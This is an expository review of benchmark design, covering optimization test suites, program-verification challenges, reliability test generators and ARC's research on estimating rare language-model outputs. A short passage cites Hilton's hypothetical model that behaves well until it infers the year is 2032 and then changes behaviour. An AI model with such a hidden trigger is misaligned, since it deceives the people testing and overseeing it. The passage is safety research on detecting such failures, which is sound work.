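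Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, say that using random instances of a test function reduces overfitting by averaging away irrelevant details, such as the location of the lowest point. The number of possible instances is unlimited. According to *Using Well-Understood Single-Objective Functions in Multiobjective Black-Box Optimization Test Suites* (2016), experimenters should normally use 10 to 15 per function, and the default instances may change from time to time so that developers don't overfit to them.

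For most of the 24 functions, the software draws each coordinate of x_opt uniformly between −4 and 4, while optimizers usually search between −5 and 5. With 20 inputs, the region that can contain the lowest point therefore makes up only 1.2% of the search space (0.8²⁰). Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *BBOB Instance Analysis*, examined 500 instances of each function and found that low values cluster towards the centre of the space. They suggest that the suite lacks functions whose lowest points are near the edge.

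The 24 basic functions are not a sample of real problems either. Hansen and colleagues call it an open question which regularities are common in practice. In *Benchmarking that Matters* (2025), Kononova, van Stein and colleagues explain that each function isolates one difficulty. The suite includes a stretched bowl, for instance, so that researchers can compare how an optimizer performs on it and on a round one. Kononova and colleagues therefore object to averaging scores over the suite to find an overall winner.

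### Programs whose errors the organizers already know

The RERS challenge (Rigorous Examination of Reactive Systems) does something similar with computer programs. Participants receive unfamiliar programs and answer true-or-false questions about them, such as whether a program can ever reach a certain error. A single run that reaches the error proves that it can be reached, but proving that it can't is much harder because the participant has to reason about every possible run.

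For the parallel programs in the 2019 challenge, the organizers began with a small random diagram of states and the transitions between them. The diagram was small enough for software to check exhaustively, so they could select some true statements about it and some false ones. They then expanded the diagram into many components running side by side, using transformations that provably preserve whether each statement is true, and translated the result into code. The organizers therefore already knew the answers for the large, complicated program that participants received.

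The questions and answers can be new every year, and the organizers keep the answers secret until the deadline. In 2019 they planned to release the problems on 1 February and collect solutions on 22 March (RERS Challenge, 2019). These measures give better protection than the TNO reliability challenge had, because TNO's hidden functions were already in the literature.

One objection is that a program grown from a random diagram may be as large as a real one but have a different structure. The organizers responded in 2019 by adding problems based on 30 industrial software components, all from the chip-making machines of one Dutch company, ASML. They disguised the components with similar transformations, so the answers were still known.

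True-or-false questions also reward guessing, because a participant who fails to find an error can answer that it is unreachable. *The RERS challenge* proposes controlling how deeply a tool must explore a program to find all its errors, so that shallow searches followed by guesses do badly.

### Optimizers that search near the centre

Optimization researchers learned from a set of older test functions how much damage a poorly chosen family of problems can do. Many of these functions have their minimum where every input is zero, which is also the centre of the search space. In 2022, Jakub Kůdela published a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about optimizers that drift towards zero whatever function they are given. His university, Brno University of Technology, reports that he found this fault in seven methods.

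Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, extended the check to 90 methods, most of them inspired by nature. He used 13 common test functions with 30 inputs. Eight have their minimum exactly at zero, four close to it, and one far away. He ran each method 20 times on every function, then moved the function by 10% of the search range and repeated the runs. A method that doesn't favour the centre should do about equally well both times. Kůdela counted a method as biased if the geometric mean, over the 13 functions, of the increase in its error after the move was at least tenfold. He found 47 of the 90 biased, including the widely cited grey wolf optimizer, the whale optimization algorithm and Harris hawks optimization.

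The table compares the average errors of LSHADE, an established optimizer, with those of the Runge Kutta optimizer from 2021. Kůdela recorded any error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸.

| Test function | LSHADE, original | LSHADE, moved | Runge Kutta, original | Runge Kutta, moved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sphere | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rastrigin | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10⁻⁸ | 29.9 |
| Ackley | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 |
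| Schwefel 2.26 (lowest far from zero) | 164 | 180 | 4,190 | 4,900 |

The Runge Kutta optimizer had the lower error on six of the 13 original functions, LSHADE did on three, and they tied on four. After the move, LSHADE had the lower error on all 13.

Testing on new functions would not have caught this fault if they had also been lowest at zero. Even if a generator had drawn thousands of them with different bumps and slopes, the Runge Kutta optimizer would probably still have looked better. Moving the lowest point away from zero exposed the fault because it changed the family of test functions.

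*A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) had already described the bias and called shifting the functions a popular way to avoid it. Replies from the developers of the criticized methods are hard to find, but *Further Commentary on the Sooty Tern Optimization Algorithm and Tunicate Swarm Algorithm* (Kwok, 2025) supports Kůdela's findings on two of those methods and explains the cause. The tunicate algorithm, for example, divides each new position by a random number between 1 and 2, which pulls it towards zero. So a developer can introduce the bias without intending to exploit the test functions.

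*The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (Xu, Zhong and Yu, 2026) shows how the choice of test functions can let such faults survive. A language model wrote optimizers, and a search procedure kept those with the best scores. In 20 searches the test functions were lowest at or near the centre, and in another 20 the lowest point moved at random for every run. With ten inputs, five of the 20 final optimizers from the first group were biased, compared with none from the second. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for two comparisons (p = 0.094). But biased code had the best score at some point in six searches of the first group and three of the second, and it survived to the end in five of those six and none of those three. Apparently the language model wrote biased code in both settings, and the fixed functions gave that code higher scores.

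Xu and colleagues also repeated Kůdela's check on more than 300 human-designed methods from two software libraries, and found that 46% were biased with five inputs. Of 312 published optimizers that language models had written, only 1.9% were biased. They suggest the rate was lower because developers mostly selected those optimizers on suites such as BBOB, where the lowest point is usually away from the centre.

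But a preference for the centre can be useful. One of the biased optimizers started its search there, and when Xu and colleagues made it start at a random point instead, its score on functions with moved lowest points fell from 0.50 to 0.23. If the lowest point could be anywhere in the middle of the space, the centre is a good place to start. Whether starting there is a sensible default or overfitting depends on where the lowest points are in real applications.

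### New instances and new kinds of function

Petelin (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, measured how much easier it is to predict the ranking of five optimizers on new instances of functions already seen than on new functions. The test problems were 15 instances of each of the 24 BBOB functions. Petelin trained one predictor that received only the function's label and another that used 85 measurements of the function's shape. A baseline always gave the optimizers' average ranking.

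On new instances of functions from the training data, the predictor given only the label misordered about 5% of optimizer pairs, compared with 10% for the predictor that measured shape and about 30% for the baseline. The label contains no information about why one optimizer beats another, so that predictor succeeded by matching each instance to its function and reusing earlier results. When Petelin held out whole functions instead, all three did about equally well.

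*A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2024) reports that predictors trained on one benchmark suite failed to beat a simple baseline on another.

A developer who tunes a rare-failure estimator by trial and error is in a similar position to Petelin's predictors. Good results on new instances show that the settings don't depend on the exact numbers in the test problems, but the settings may still fail on another kind of system.

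### Random limit-state functions

Reliability researchers seem to have rarely used random problem generators. The main public collections are fixed lists of functions. Eamon and colleagues came closer with 198 variations on one beam formula.

One reason may be that reliability problems with known answers are harder to construct. An optimization problem needs one known point, while a reliability problem needs the probability of an entire region. BBOB's random shifts don't work for reliability problems, because moving a failure region towards or away from the origin changes its probability. Rotations can still be used when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Their joint distribution is the same in every direction, so rotating the failure region about the origin leaves P_f unchanged.

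A generator could also draw random functions from a Gaussian process, the model that surrogate methods such as AK-MCS already use to approximate g, and use them as test problems. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (2010), by Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, uses the same model to derive strategies for choosing the next run. If g has mean m and standard deviation s at every input, the average of P_f over all draws is Φ(−m/s), or 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ when m is 4s. Individual draws can differ greatly from this average, so each would need its own reference probability. A sum of random waves can approximate each function and is quick to compute, so the roughly 300 million evaluations needed for a 1% error at that probability are feasible.

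The designer also has to choose how quickly g varies, which largely determines how well surrogates do. In a common version of the model, the values of g at two points a distance d apart have correlation exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. With 100 input variables, two typical samples are about 14 apart. If ℓ is 1, their correlation is about 10⁻⁴³, so knowing g at one sample tells you essentially nothing about g at the other. If ℓ is 14, the correlation is about 0.6 and a surrogate can learn a good deal. In both cases, every function fits the assumptions of a Gaussian-process surrogate exactly, an advantage the surrogate would not have on a real structure.

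### A generator with two flat boundaries

A simpler generator makes the answer exact. It uses 100 independent standard normal inputs, and the system fails beyond either of two flat boundaries, each at distance β = 4 from the origin in its own random direction. To draw a problem, the program takes a vector of 100 random normal numbers and scales it to length 1, giving a direction a. It draws a second vector, subtracts the part that points along a, and scales the rest to length 1, giving a perpendicular direction b. The limit-state function is

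g(x) = min(4 − a·x, 4 − b·x).

Because a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, a·x and b·x are independent standard normal variables. Each exceeds 4 with probability p = Φ(−4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The failure probability is therefore

P_f = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² ≈ 6.33 × 10⁻⁵.

Crude Monte Carlo would need about 1.6 million runs to estimate this with a relative error of 10%.

A method that finds only one boundary estimates the failure probability as p, which is half the correct value. The first-order method does this when it stops at a single design point. Importance sampling centred on one design point usually does the same, because the chance that any of 450 samples lands beyond the other boundary is about 1.4%. The generator is a good test of whether these methods search for a second failure region, and developers cannot prepare for it by memorizing the directions.

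However, P_f is the same in every problem. A dishonest developer could write a method that returns 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ without running the system, and even an honest one could tune a method's settings until its estimates reached that value. The designer can prevent this by randomly drawing a separate distance for each boundary in each problem. The exact P_f is then 1 − (1 − Φ(−β₁))(1 − Φ(−β₂)).

With both distances fixed at 4, the problems are also less varied than they look, because each is a rotated copy of every other. Many estimators work equally well in all directions, and testing one of these on a thousand new problems is equivalent to running it a thousand times on one problem with different random seeds. Hansen and colleagues similarly point out that if an optimizer ignores absolute position, testing it on shifted functions is equivalent to changing its starting point.

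### Why more flat problems don't help

Every boundary in this family is flat, which favours methods that assume flat boundaries. A method written for the family could estimate the gradient of g at a random input from 101 runs, which almost always gives one direction exactly. It could then move along that direction to the opposite side of the origin, where the other boundary determines g, and find the second direction from another 101 runs. It would then know both boundaries and could calculate P_f exactly, after 202 runs in total. Importance sampling centred on both design points needs about 450 runs for a 10% error, plus the runs used to find those points. The method that assumes flatness would therefore win on every problem the generator could draw.

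Now suppose each boundary bends slightly away from the origin. Let S be the sum of the squares of the inputs in the 98 directions perpendicular to both a and b, and let the system fail when a·x or b·x exceeds 4 + 0.005S. The two design points don't move, but the curvature adds up over the 98 directions, as it did in the function with 99 squares. S is about 98 in a typical sample, so a·x or b·x must usually exceed about 4.49, instead of 4, for the system to fail.

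The failure probability falls to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. It is still easy to compute because it depends on S only through a one-dimensional integral. The method that assumes flat boundaries finds both design points and again gives 6.33 × 10⁻⁵, which is now about 8.5 times the true value. Importance sampling around the same points still reaches a 10% error, with about 700 runs. Even a method that missed one boundary but estimated the other correctly would be wrong by only a factor of two.

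The flat family also hides other faults. Subset simulation can lose one of the two equally probable regions and still give roughly the right answer, as it did on Breitung's four-region function. A designer could expose that weakness by drawing different distances for the two regions and multiplying one of the two terms by a random positive constant, which leaves P_f unchanged.

A broader generator could mix flat and curved boundaries, vary their number and rescale their terms, and still produce problems with known answers. The designer would have to decide how often each feature appears, and that choice can determine which method wins. Suppose the flat method is exact on flat problems and 8.5 times too high on curved ones, while importance sampling has a 10% relative error on both. If the score is the average absolute error in the logarithm of P_f, importance sampling wins when more than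 about 4% of the problems are curved.

Whether the right share is 1% or 50% depends on the systems engineers actually analyse, so drawing more problems can't settle it. The designer would need a sample of real cases, like the one the RERS organizers obtained from ASML. Without such a sample, a generator can rule out memorized answers but may still draw every problem from a biased family.

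## Rare outputs of small language models: a test with a held-out half

A trained language model can supply thousands of test problems that nobody wrote to suit a particular estimator. Given some text, the model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest score. If the text is random, each token has some probability of being the output, and for many tokens this probability is tiny.

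*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four estimators on these rare outputs. Wu and Hilton did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimates to prevent catastrophic behaviour by AI systems. A failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen once people run a model on far more inputs, or on different ones.

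### The testbed

The testbed uses three small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each of eight distributions. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another random English words, and another pieces of Python code that end in a colon. For each model and distribution, they used the share of inputs on which the model output a given token as that token's reference probability. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

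Each target token defines one problem, in which the system "fails" when the model outputs the target. The limit-state function g is the highest score among the other tokens minus the target's score. Using 256 tokens for each combination of three models and eight distributions would give 6,144 problems, but the hexadecimal distribution had only 159 suitable tokens for the 2-layer model and 135 for the 4-layer model, which leaves 5,926.

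The evaluation budget was about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With crude Monte Carlo, that many random inputs would produce a token of probability 10⁻⁵ an average of 0.66 times, and a token of probability 10⁻⁹ in about one run out of 15,000.

### Four estimators

Two of the estimators use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at that position raises the target's score, and makes the helpful tokens more probable. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It can therefore account for tokens that raise the score only when they appear together, which ITGIS can't. In both methods, a temperature setting controls how strongly sampling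 favours high scores.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can estimate the probability of a target output without finding an input that produces it. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records the activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its scores. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else, and combines every first part with every second part. From 2¹⁶ inputs, this makes 2³² synthetic activations, as many as the number of inputs used to compute the reference values. A sorting trick keeps the computation manageable. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target. It is accurate if the two parts are independent, which they may not be even though they are uncorrelated.

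Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses it to calculate how often the gap would close.

### Safeguards and results

Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and finalized the methods before running them on the other four. They report qualitatively the same results on both halves. Because they drew the target tokens at random, they couldn't leave out tokens on which a method did badly. Few of the comparisons in structural reliability had either safeguard.

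Wu and Hilton chose the temperatures for ITGIS and MHIS separately for each distribution, including the four held-out ones. They tuned on output tokens more common than the test tokens. A user could do the same, because the probabilities of more common tokens are easier to measure. The held-out results therefore show how the methods perform after tuning on each new distribution, and a user who kept the old temperatures might do worse.

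Both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about the paper, GLD was barely better than giving the best constant answer for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC suggests that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

The ranking is unlikely to come from selective reporting, because the method that ARC most wanted to succeed did not perform best. ARC is more interested in methods like QLD, which extrapolate from a model's activations, than in methods that search for inputs. It acknowledges that it left out more advanced sampling methods because of this preference, and that they might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS. The testbed may therefore understate how well search methods can do.

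### Independent tokens, short outputs and small models

In all eight distributions, Wu and Hilton drew the token at each position independently of the others. The inputs are therefore jumbles of English words, without the grammar or meaning that connects words in a real prompt. ITGIS requires this independence, and MHIS is much easier to implement with it. QLD and GLD need only random samples, so they could run unchanged on realistic text. The choice of inputs therefore suits ITGIS and MHIS, the two methods that performed best. Nobody has run the four methods on text with correlated tokens, so it is unknown how much this choice helped them.

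A single output token is also unlikely to be a safety problem because, as ARC points out, a developer worried about one token could block it. The failures that worry ARC would involve long answers or a series of actions, where many different outputs count as the same failure. For example, an estimate of the chance that a model writes code with a security flaw has to cover a huge variety of flawed programs.

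The models are tiny by current standards, and the better of the two importance samplers differs between the one-layer and four-layer models. These results are therefore a poor basis for predicting which method would do best on a model with a hundred layers.

The number of test problems also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 256 tokens in one setting share a model and an input distribution, so they are more like repeated measurements than 256 separate systems. Evidence about how a method would do on a new distribution comes from just eight distributions, all chosen by the researchers. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the work, Hilton (2025) said that results varied a lot between distributions and that some were probably much harder than others.

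### When searching for the failure is hopeless

Wu and Hilton describe a case in which importance sampling would fail completely. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, and a failure means that the first 30 bits are all zero. The failure probability is then about 2⁻³⁰, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, near the bottom of the testbed's range.

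Nobody knows how to choose inputs that make such outputs more common. Whatever distribution an importance sampler tries, about one input in a billion will fail, so with 65,536 runs it will almost always return zero. But an analyst can easily estimate the probability by treating the output bits as independent, measuring how often each of the 30 bits is zero in the same runs, and multiplying the 30 shares. Each share is within about 0.4% of one half, so the product is typically within about 2% of the right answer.

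Adding problems like this to the testbed could reverse its ranking. Suppose that on ordinary tokens, importance sampling is typically wrong by a factor of about 3 and an independence-based method by a factor of 10, which are errors of about 0.5 and 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Suppose also that on hash-like problems, the independence-based method is exact and importance sampling returns zero. The user of importance sampling then guesses 10⁻⁷, the middle of the range, and is off by 1 on average if the true probabilities are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. Under these assumptions, the independence-based method has the lower average error once more than a third of the problems are hash-like.

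No ordinary language model computes SHA-256, but Hilton offers a less artificial example. A model might behave well until it infers that the year is 2032, then behave completely differently. To trigger the failure, a tester would have to write documents that lead the model to infer that date, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them. Hilton hopes that a method that examines the model's internals could find the trigger without such documents. This is a reasonable argument for developing such methods, though QLD, which analyzes only the last layer, is far from being able to find such a trigger. ARC has since moved to estimation in networks with random weights, which have less structure to find.

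### A correction that uses the answers

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the reference probability is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is right and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so being off by a given factor counts as much at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. (ARC's post prints the formula with the two probabilities swapped.) The loss is infinite when p is zero, and the importance samplers often returned zero.

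To avoid infinite scores, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each method in each setting. For each token, they fitted them on the other tokens, so a token's own reference probability did not affect its correction. This protects against overfitting to individual tokens.

However, the correction can hide faults that would matter to a user. A method whose estimates are always ten times too low would have a loss of 6.70 on every token, but with a = 10 its loss would fall to zero. If a method returns zero for half the tokens, the correction replaces those zeros with the small positive number b. The corrected scores show how well a method could do if its user already knew the probabilities of about 255 similar rare outputs. In practice, the user doesn't know them, because they are what the method is supposed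 to estimate.

A correction that a user fits on more common outputs might be wrong for the rare ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that QLD overestimates most for the rarest tokens, so such a correction would be too small. They rescored the methods without a correction, using a new loss that stays finite at zero, and added their own estimator.

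### Costs of high and low estimates

The Itakura–Saito loss is much larger for low estimates than for high ones. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − ln 10 − 1 = 6.70, while one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + ln 10 − 1 = 1.40. The gap widens with larger errors, because the loss grows in proportion to the error for underestimates but only with its logarithm for overestimates.

Parulekar and Liu's loss has an adjustable number, α, that controls this asymmetry. The loss is

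q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

with the integral running from q to p. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives a loss that treats high and low estimates alike. The table compares these two with the squared error of the base-10 logarithm.

| Estimate | Itakura–Saito (α = 2) | Symmetric (α = 1.5) | Squared log error |
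|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times too low | 6.70 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 10 times too high | 1.40 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 59.3 | 9 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.91 | 59.3 | 9 |

The choice of loss alone can decide a comparison. Suppose one method overestimates all 256 tokens tenfold, while another is exactly right on 255 tokens and 1,000 times too low on the last. The first method has the lower average Itakura–Saito loss (1.40 against 3.88), but the second has the lower average symmetric loss (0.23 against 2.96).

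Wu and Hilton had a good reason to choose the Itakura–Saito loss. It is a proper scoring rule, so an uncertain forecaster does best by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. If a failure probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the average is 5.05 × 10⁻⁷, which is the right number for predicting how many failures to expect. Squared log error instead rewards an answer of 10⁻⁷, about five times too low for that purpose. Parulekar and Liu call their loss proper for every α, but the average is the best answer only when α = 2, because of the factor q^(α−2), which makes errors count about equally at every rarity. With α = 1.5, the best answer in this example is 10⁻⁷, the same as for squared log error.

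The right α also depends on how people will use the estimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for general benchmarking, around 2 for monitoring the safety of a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a missed failure does much more harm than a false alarm.

### Subset simulation on activations

Parulekar and Liu's estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), is a form of subset simulation. Ordinary subset simulation moves samples by small steps, which is difficult with text because tokens have no values in between. GA-AMLS moves the model's activations instead:

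- It collects activations from 65,536 random inputs and fits a probability distribution to them. The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, because extreme activations are fairly common in language models.
- It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and ranks them by how close the target token is to having the highest score.
- It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy 900 small steps at random through the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the current threshold.
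- It repeats this until the target has the highest score. A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

The method therefore estimates the failure probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the probability on real inputs. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

The table gives the average losses over the eight distributions. Losses in the upper three rows are not comparable with those in the lower three.

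| α | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 443 | 453 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.87 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS beat QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution under the symmetric loss, but QLD won all 24 under the asymmetric loss with α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, which the asymmetric loss penalizes lightly, while GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal with two older losses, squared log error and Itakura–Saito, so it does not depend on their new loss. They reported the reversal prominently, although the symmetric results alone would have shown a clear win for their own method.

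The ranking of QLD and the importance samplers also reversed. Wu and Hilton found that both importance samplers outperformed QLD, and a later post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, cites their work as finding importance sampling best. In Parulekar and Liu's averages, QLD beats both importance samplers on every model under both losses.

At least two changes contributed to this reversal. Removing the correction exposed the importance samplers' zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug they found in Wu and Hilton's public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results. QLD was ARC's preferred method, yet the bug remained until another team used the code. The published averages don't show how much of the reversal comes from each change.

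The size of the importance samplers' losses means little, because it depends on ε. With α = 2 and the value of ε in the table, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵, so a few estimates of zero for the more common tokens determine the average. A larger ε would make these losses much smaller, and Parulekar and Liu report that the importance samplers' position relative to the other methods changed at the largest values they tried. The comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS was stable across nearly the whole range of ε.

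GA-AMLS used much more computation than the other methods. On the 2-layer model, an estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD, not counting the shared work of collecting activations. GA-AMLS needed 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as QLD, and more than 100 times as many as the forward passes in ITGIS. The computation for one GA-AMLS estimate would be enough for several million ordinary runs of the model. With that many runs, crude Monte Carlo would produce dozens of hits on average for a token with probability near 10⁻⁵ and would probably be more accurate than any of the four methods, though it would still be useless for a token at 10⁻⁸. The most accurate method at equal computation could therefore differ between the two ends of the range.

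### Familiar distributions

Parulekar and Liu followed the same rule as Wu and Hilton, developing their method on the first four distributions and fixing it before testing on the last four. But Wu and Hilton had published results for the same eight distributions in 2024, so anyone designing a new method could already see which settings made the importance samplers return zero and where QLD went wrong. Although the last four distributions weren't used to tune GA-AMLS, the earlier results on them could have informed its design.

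There is no sign that this made much difference. Under the symmetric loss, GA-AMLS averaged lower on the last four distributions than on the first four for every model. On the 4-layer model, for example, it averaged 14 on the last four and 41 on the first four. QLD's averages were also lower on the last four for every model. For GA-AMLS, the main reason is the hexadecimal distribution, one of the first four, where it had by far its worst results. That distribution also explains the near tie on the 2-layer model, where GA-AMLS would average 19 and QLD 52 without it.

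Parulekar and Liu traced some of these errors to the fitted distribution. They estimated the probabilities of 12 hexadecimal tokens on the 2-layer model, using fitted distributions with different tails. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% for their default and none for a distribution with even heavier tails. They kept the default in the main results, although the heavier tails would have made their method look better on its hardest distribution.

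A user would not detect such errors by repeating the analysis. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times each on 264 tokens. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error, and the rest came from differences between tokens. Several runs can agree closely and all be wrong, as they can with subset simulation on Breitung's piecewise function.

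### Noise in the reference probabilities

Even 4.3 billion samples are too few to estimate the probabilities of the rarest tokens precisely. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the expected number of hits is 4.29, so the reference value has a relative error of 1/√4.29, or about 48%. The error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. About 22% of the test problems have reference values that come from only 5 to 19 hits.

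Wu and Hilton's token selection adds a bias. They included a token if its measured probability was at least 10⁻⁹, which takes five hits. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has an expected count of 2.15, and the Poisson distribution gives it a 6.7% chance of five or more hits. If it is included, its reference value is at least 1.16 × 10⁻⁹, more than twice its true probability. If true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 11% of the tokens with 5 to 19 hits have true probabilities below 10⁻⁹.

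Tokens just above the limit have the opposite problem, because those whose counts are low by chance drop out. A token at exactly 10⁻⁹ passes 43% of the time, and when it passes, its reference value averages 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. A perfect estimate then looks too low, which gives a small advantage to methods that overestimate.

This noise hardly matters for the current methods. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, a perfect estimate for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would score about 0.1 on average instead of zero, while a tenfold overestimate scores 1.40. Parulekar and Liu put the noise at no more than 0.19 on the base-10 logarithmic scale for tokens with at least five hits, while the methods' own errors have a spread of 0.6 to 3.1. The noise would matter much more when comparing two methods that were both accurate to within 30%.

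Removing the tokens with the noisiest references, those with fewer than 20 hits, changes one result. On the 2-layer model, with the tokens from all distributions pooled, GA-AMLS's average symmetric loss rises from 40 to 45 and QLD's falls from 53 to 38, so QLD wins instead. This happens mainly because GA-AMLS has its largest advantage on the rarest tokens, not because their references are noisy. On tokens with 50 to 199 hits, whose references are accurate to about 14% or better, GA-AMLS still beats QLD on all three models. On the most common tokens, with at least 2,000 hits, QLD wins on the 2-layer and 4-layer models. The overall winner therefore depends partly on how many tokens of each rarity the test includes. The chosen range and the models' vocabulary determined that mix, without regard to which rarities matter in practice.

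### Larger models and fewer reference samples

Wu and Hilton could draw billions of reference samples because their models were tiny and each sample took a single run. Researchers who test larger models on whole answers have to accept much weaker references. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied five models trained to refuse harmful requests. For each of 313 such requests, they estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer, as judged by another model. They used importance sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. This matched crude Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

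These failures resemble what developers worry about much more than a randomly chosen token does. But the reference for each request came from 10,000 answers, so a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴ would appear once on average, and the reference would have a relative error of 100%. The test therefore can't be used to check estimates at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. A method could be accurate for harmful answers that appear once in a thousand attempts and still miss a rarer kind that the altered model never produces.

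Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activations. They report better efficiency and reliability than crude Monte Carlo on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. The method depends on the activations giving some early sign of the failure. If a harmful answer looked ordinary until its last few words, shifting the sampling would help little, just as subset simulation gains little when the values of g do not point towards the main failing region.

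## The White-Box Estimation Challenge: randomly drawn networks and a private seed

In 2026 ARC also ran a public contest on estimation in random networks with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. A program draws the networks, so the organizers, unlike TNO, can rank entries on new ones that no entrant has seen. But entrants estimate average outputs, not the probabilities of rare events, so a good score is not direct evidence that a method can estimate rare failures. The organizers' choice of network shape had a large effect on which methods did well.

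### The task and the score

In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants submit a program that receives a neural network's weights and returns each neuron's average output over standard normal inputs. Only the last layer counts towards the score. Entrants may use any method, including running the network on sampled inputs. Each network is a multilayer perceptron with L layers of n neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative sum with zero (ReLU). The generator draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n.

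A failure probability is also the average of a function that equals 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise. But the contest's averages are much easier to estimate by sampling. In Phase 1, 65,000 random inputs were typically enough to estimate a neuron's average to within about 0.001. If a failure had a probability of 10⁻⁸, that many inputs would almost certainly include no failures.

The grader multiplies an entry's mean squared error by the share of the computation budget it used, and the lowest score wins. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, an entrant's write-up, explains that shares below a tenth count as a tenth. A software library counts the arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. If an entry goes over budget on a network, the grader replaces its answers with zeros.

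A warm-up round used 8 layers of 256 neurons and a budget of 6.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per network. The table gives the settings for the two prize rounds, taken from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
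| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Operations allowed per network | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.20 × 10¹² |
| Time limit per network | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Submissions per team per day | 50 | 10 |
| Prize money | $50,000 | $100,000 |

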